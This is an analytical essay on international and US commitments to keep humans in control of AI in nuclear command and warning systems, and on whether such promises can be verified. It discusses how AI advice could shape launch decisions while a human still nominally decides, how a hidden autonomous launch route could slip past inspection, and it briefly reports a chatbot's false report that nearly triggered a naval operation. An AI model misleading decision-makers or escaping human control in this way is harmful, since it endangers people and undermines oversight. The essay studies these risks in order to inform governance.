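In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of the safeguards the act lists is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. Another is that crews check messages from commanders to make sure a launch order is genuine.

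This wording has a firmer legal basis than a leader's statement, because a new President cannot drop it without Congress. But Congress wrote only what AI "should not" do, attached no penalty and withheld no money. The wording mainly protects the last task, executing, and presupposes that the President decides. An AI system that gave the President a false warning would not obviously breach it, provided people carried out the resulting order.

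Some members of Congress have wanted a stricter law. A bipartisan bill in 2023 would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control", but Congress did not pass it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Both proposals concern launching, so they too would leave AI's use in warning and advice unrestricted.

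### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded that governments maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to declare in published policies that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

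The demand applies to the whole command system and so to all five tasks. The Assembly listed its worries about the technology, including malfunction, intrusion, hallucination and automation bias. But it did not ask governments to take any specific step against hacking, such as testing the software against attackers or keeping a second channel that bypasses it. The resolution is not legally binding.

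The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani summarised the reasons in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. France, Britain and the United States said the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in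 how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the only opportunities the resolution mentions are in disarmament, such as checking that countries have given up weapons. But it is a weak reason to vote against. The resolution does not ask anyone to remove AI from nuclear command, and France and Britain had already promised human control in terms about as broad. Mennesson and Harjani suggest a more convincing motive, which is that the nuclear-armed states do not want to face the expectations that even a non-binding resolution creates.

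Other votes that day support this reading. A resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. France, Britain, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. These five seem to mind the Assembly discussing their nuclear weapons more than military AI. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions.

The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda again for its next session, which opened in September 2026. Mennesson and Harjani expect the hardest work to be agreeing on what counts as control and oversight, and on how to hold a government to account when it keeps its command system secret.

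### The Shenzhen understanding

The most recent promise came from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The public knows of it mainly through US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

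Neither government appears to have published a text, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither has explained how the understanding will work. China's official account is more general than Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military operations or present this as an agreement between the two leaders. Xi had already used similar words at the White House in September, when, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Trump was resisting curbs on AI.

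Trump's description was vaguer still. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In late September he had said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported. Bessent may still be right about what the leaders said to each other, but China could later deny having promised anything about military operations, and nobody could point to a document showing otherwise.

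Bessent's wording also leaves unclear which actions it covers. A nuclear attack or an invasion is clearly a "major military operation", and shooting down one incoming missile probably is not. A salvo of interceptors over another country's territory or a cyberattack on a power grid might or might not count. Bessent's first sentence refers to "any military decisions", which would rule out the automatic mode of a ship's Phalanx gun if both countries took it literally, but they almost certainly do not. American policy on autonomous weapons specifically allows systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as an operator supervises them.

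"Launched" is another vague word, because a person could start an operation and then leave the machine to run it. A promise that a human will be "involved" is weaker than a promise that a human will be in control. If a President switched on the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, a government could argue that he was "involved" in a later launch, even if he was asleep when it happened.

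Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen that day and issued a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought, and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no date for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). If the dialogue takes place, it could meet Russia's objection that the nuclear-armed states should discuss AI among themselves first.

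### What the promises permit

| Promise | Legal force | Tasks it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French formula, 2022 | National policy | All five, where an action is "critical" | Human control or involvement |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political statement | Deciding | Human control |
| American defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statute without a penalty | Mainly executing | Positive human action |
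| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | Not binding | All five | Human control and oversight |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | No published text | Deciding on "major" operations | A human "involved" |

A government could fully keep the US–China promise of 2024 and still rely on AI right up to the decision. One program could detect the missiles, another could merge the sensor data and estimate a 97% chance of attack, and a language model could recommend a response and draft the order, which the President would then approve. The promise does not require the President to have an independent source of information or the time to use it.

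In spring 2026, a chatbot's false report nearly led to an operation against a Chinese ship. That operation would not have breached any of these promises either, because people planned it and would have given the order to board.

This gap is at least partly deliberate. France, Britain and the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution because they think AI could improve nuclear command, and faster or more accurate warning is one of the most obvious improvements. They have some reason to think so. But the promises do not distinguish between using AI as a cross-check and passing all sensor data through an AI program before it reaches the President. Officials could install either and truthfully say that a human still decides.

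### The Pentagon's push for speed

In January 2026, meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first". It calls for the military to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and one of its main projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model does what its designers and users intend.

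The strategy covers the armed forces in general, and certification should keep a month-old model out of the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) itself. But the Pentagon reportedly has no guidance specific to AI in NC3, although classified rules may exist. Without such guidance, officials must decide for themselves whether a language model that summarises intelligence for a nuclear commander counts as part of NC3. If they decide it doesn't, the model falls under the 30-day target instead of the stricter nuclear standards.

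The strategy also directed officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it thought today's models were not reliable enough to run. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March 2026.

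During that quarrel, according to *The Washington Post*, a Pentagon official asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile on its way to the United States. The Pentagon's side came away believing that it would have to phone Anthropic first. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Whoever is right, a warning centre with minutes to act cannot depend on phoning a supplier, so any limits have to be clear before the system enters service.

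The law matters in this dispute because an "any lawful use" standard would let the military use a model for anything that Congress and existing treaties have not forbidden. They have forbidden very little use of AI in nuclear warning and advice.

### Could anyone verify a promise about software?

Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, and under past treaties they sent inspectors to look at the missiles. The last such treaty between the United States and Russia, New START, expired in February 2026. Software is much harder to inspect because satellites cannot see it, a technician can copy it in seconds, and the version inspectors examine may be replaced the next day.

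Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one character in the file produces a different string. A government could hand over the string for its approved launch software without revealing the software. Inspectors who visited later could recalculate the string to check whether the file had changed. But they would know only about the file they were shown, so they could not tell whether another computer in the building could also send a launch order.

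Spot checks would not help much either. If one of the estimated 250 systems in American nuclear command contained a hidden way to launch without a person, inspectors who examined 25 systems at random would have a 10% chance of examining that one. To raise the chance to 90%, they would have to examine 225, and they would still have to recognise the hidden launch method.

Inspections of a warning system could make a government's promises about it more believable, but they could also make the system easier to hack, because inspectors would learn how to attack it. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow them for that reason.

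Physical barriers are easier to check than programs. Inspectors could examine the hardware to confirm that a missile cannot fire until two people turn keys in separate switches, and that the wiring has no other route to the launch circuit. Kimball's condition that AI warning should have no physical connection to launch authority is partly verifiable for the same reason. Inspectors would still have to trust that nobody rewired the switches after the inspection.

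Outsiders probably could not verify a promise that no leader will take advice from a language model in a crisis. The promise would have to cover every aide with a phone, and outsiders would have to rely on leaks, defectors and intercepted messages to detect a breach. A government can still make its promises more believable by publishing its rules for AI in warning centres, describing how its exercises test them, and inviting fail-safe reviews by people who do not answer to the officers in charge. These steps are weaker than inspection, but they would let other governments compare what they observe with what the government says it does.

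### For and against binding rules

A binding rule would last longer than a leader's statement. The American half of the 2024 promise came from a President with two months left in office. A treaty or statute would also force governments to settle on definitions. A shared rule might reduce each side's fear that the other is automating its forces, a fear that gives them a reason to automate.

A rule against letting machines decide on nuclear use would also require little of the countries that made the promise, since they say they don't want to do this. Cheating would bring limited gains, because a secret retaliation system cannot deter anyone. But the temptation to cheat would remain, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter in secret anyway.

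Opponents reply that a rule nobody can verify restrains only honest governments. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is their best example, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it. The treaty still did some good by making such weapons disreputable, but a country would have been wrong to rely on it for protection.

A ban would also be hard to word. A ban on "AI" in early warning could cover the automatic plume detection that satellites have used since the 1970s, and a ban on "trained models" could become outdated as the technology changes. A strict rule might also keep out software that would have recognised a false alarm. Saltini and Pan's objection applies to any rule that only requires a human in the loop, because a government could obey such a rule and still run a high risk of accidental launch.

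These objections are weaker against a rule about the launch decision than against a ban on AI in warning, where compliance is hard to check and states could lose a lot by giving up a useful tool. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes much further than either measure and would remove the problem by eliminating the weapons. It had 74 parties in October 2025, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

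Binding rules can also cover warning systems without mentioning software. In a 1971 agreement with no expiry date, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Interference would include hacking. Neither country has to reveal its software to comply, and the message is useful whether or not the system contains AI. However, a government may be reluctant to admit that somebody has broken into its warning network. A notice also helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not reach them.

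China is not a party to that agreement. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If they extended that channel to false alarms and suspected break-ins in their warning systems, they would have something close to the 1971 agreement.
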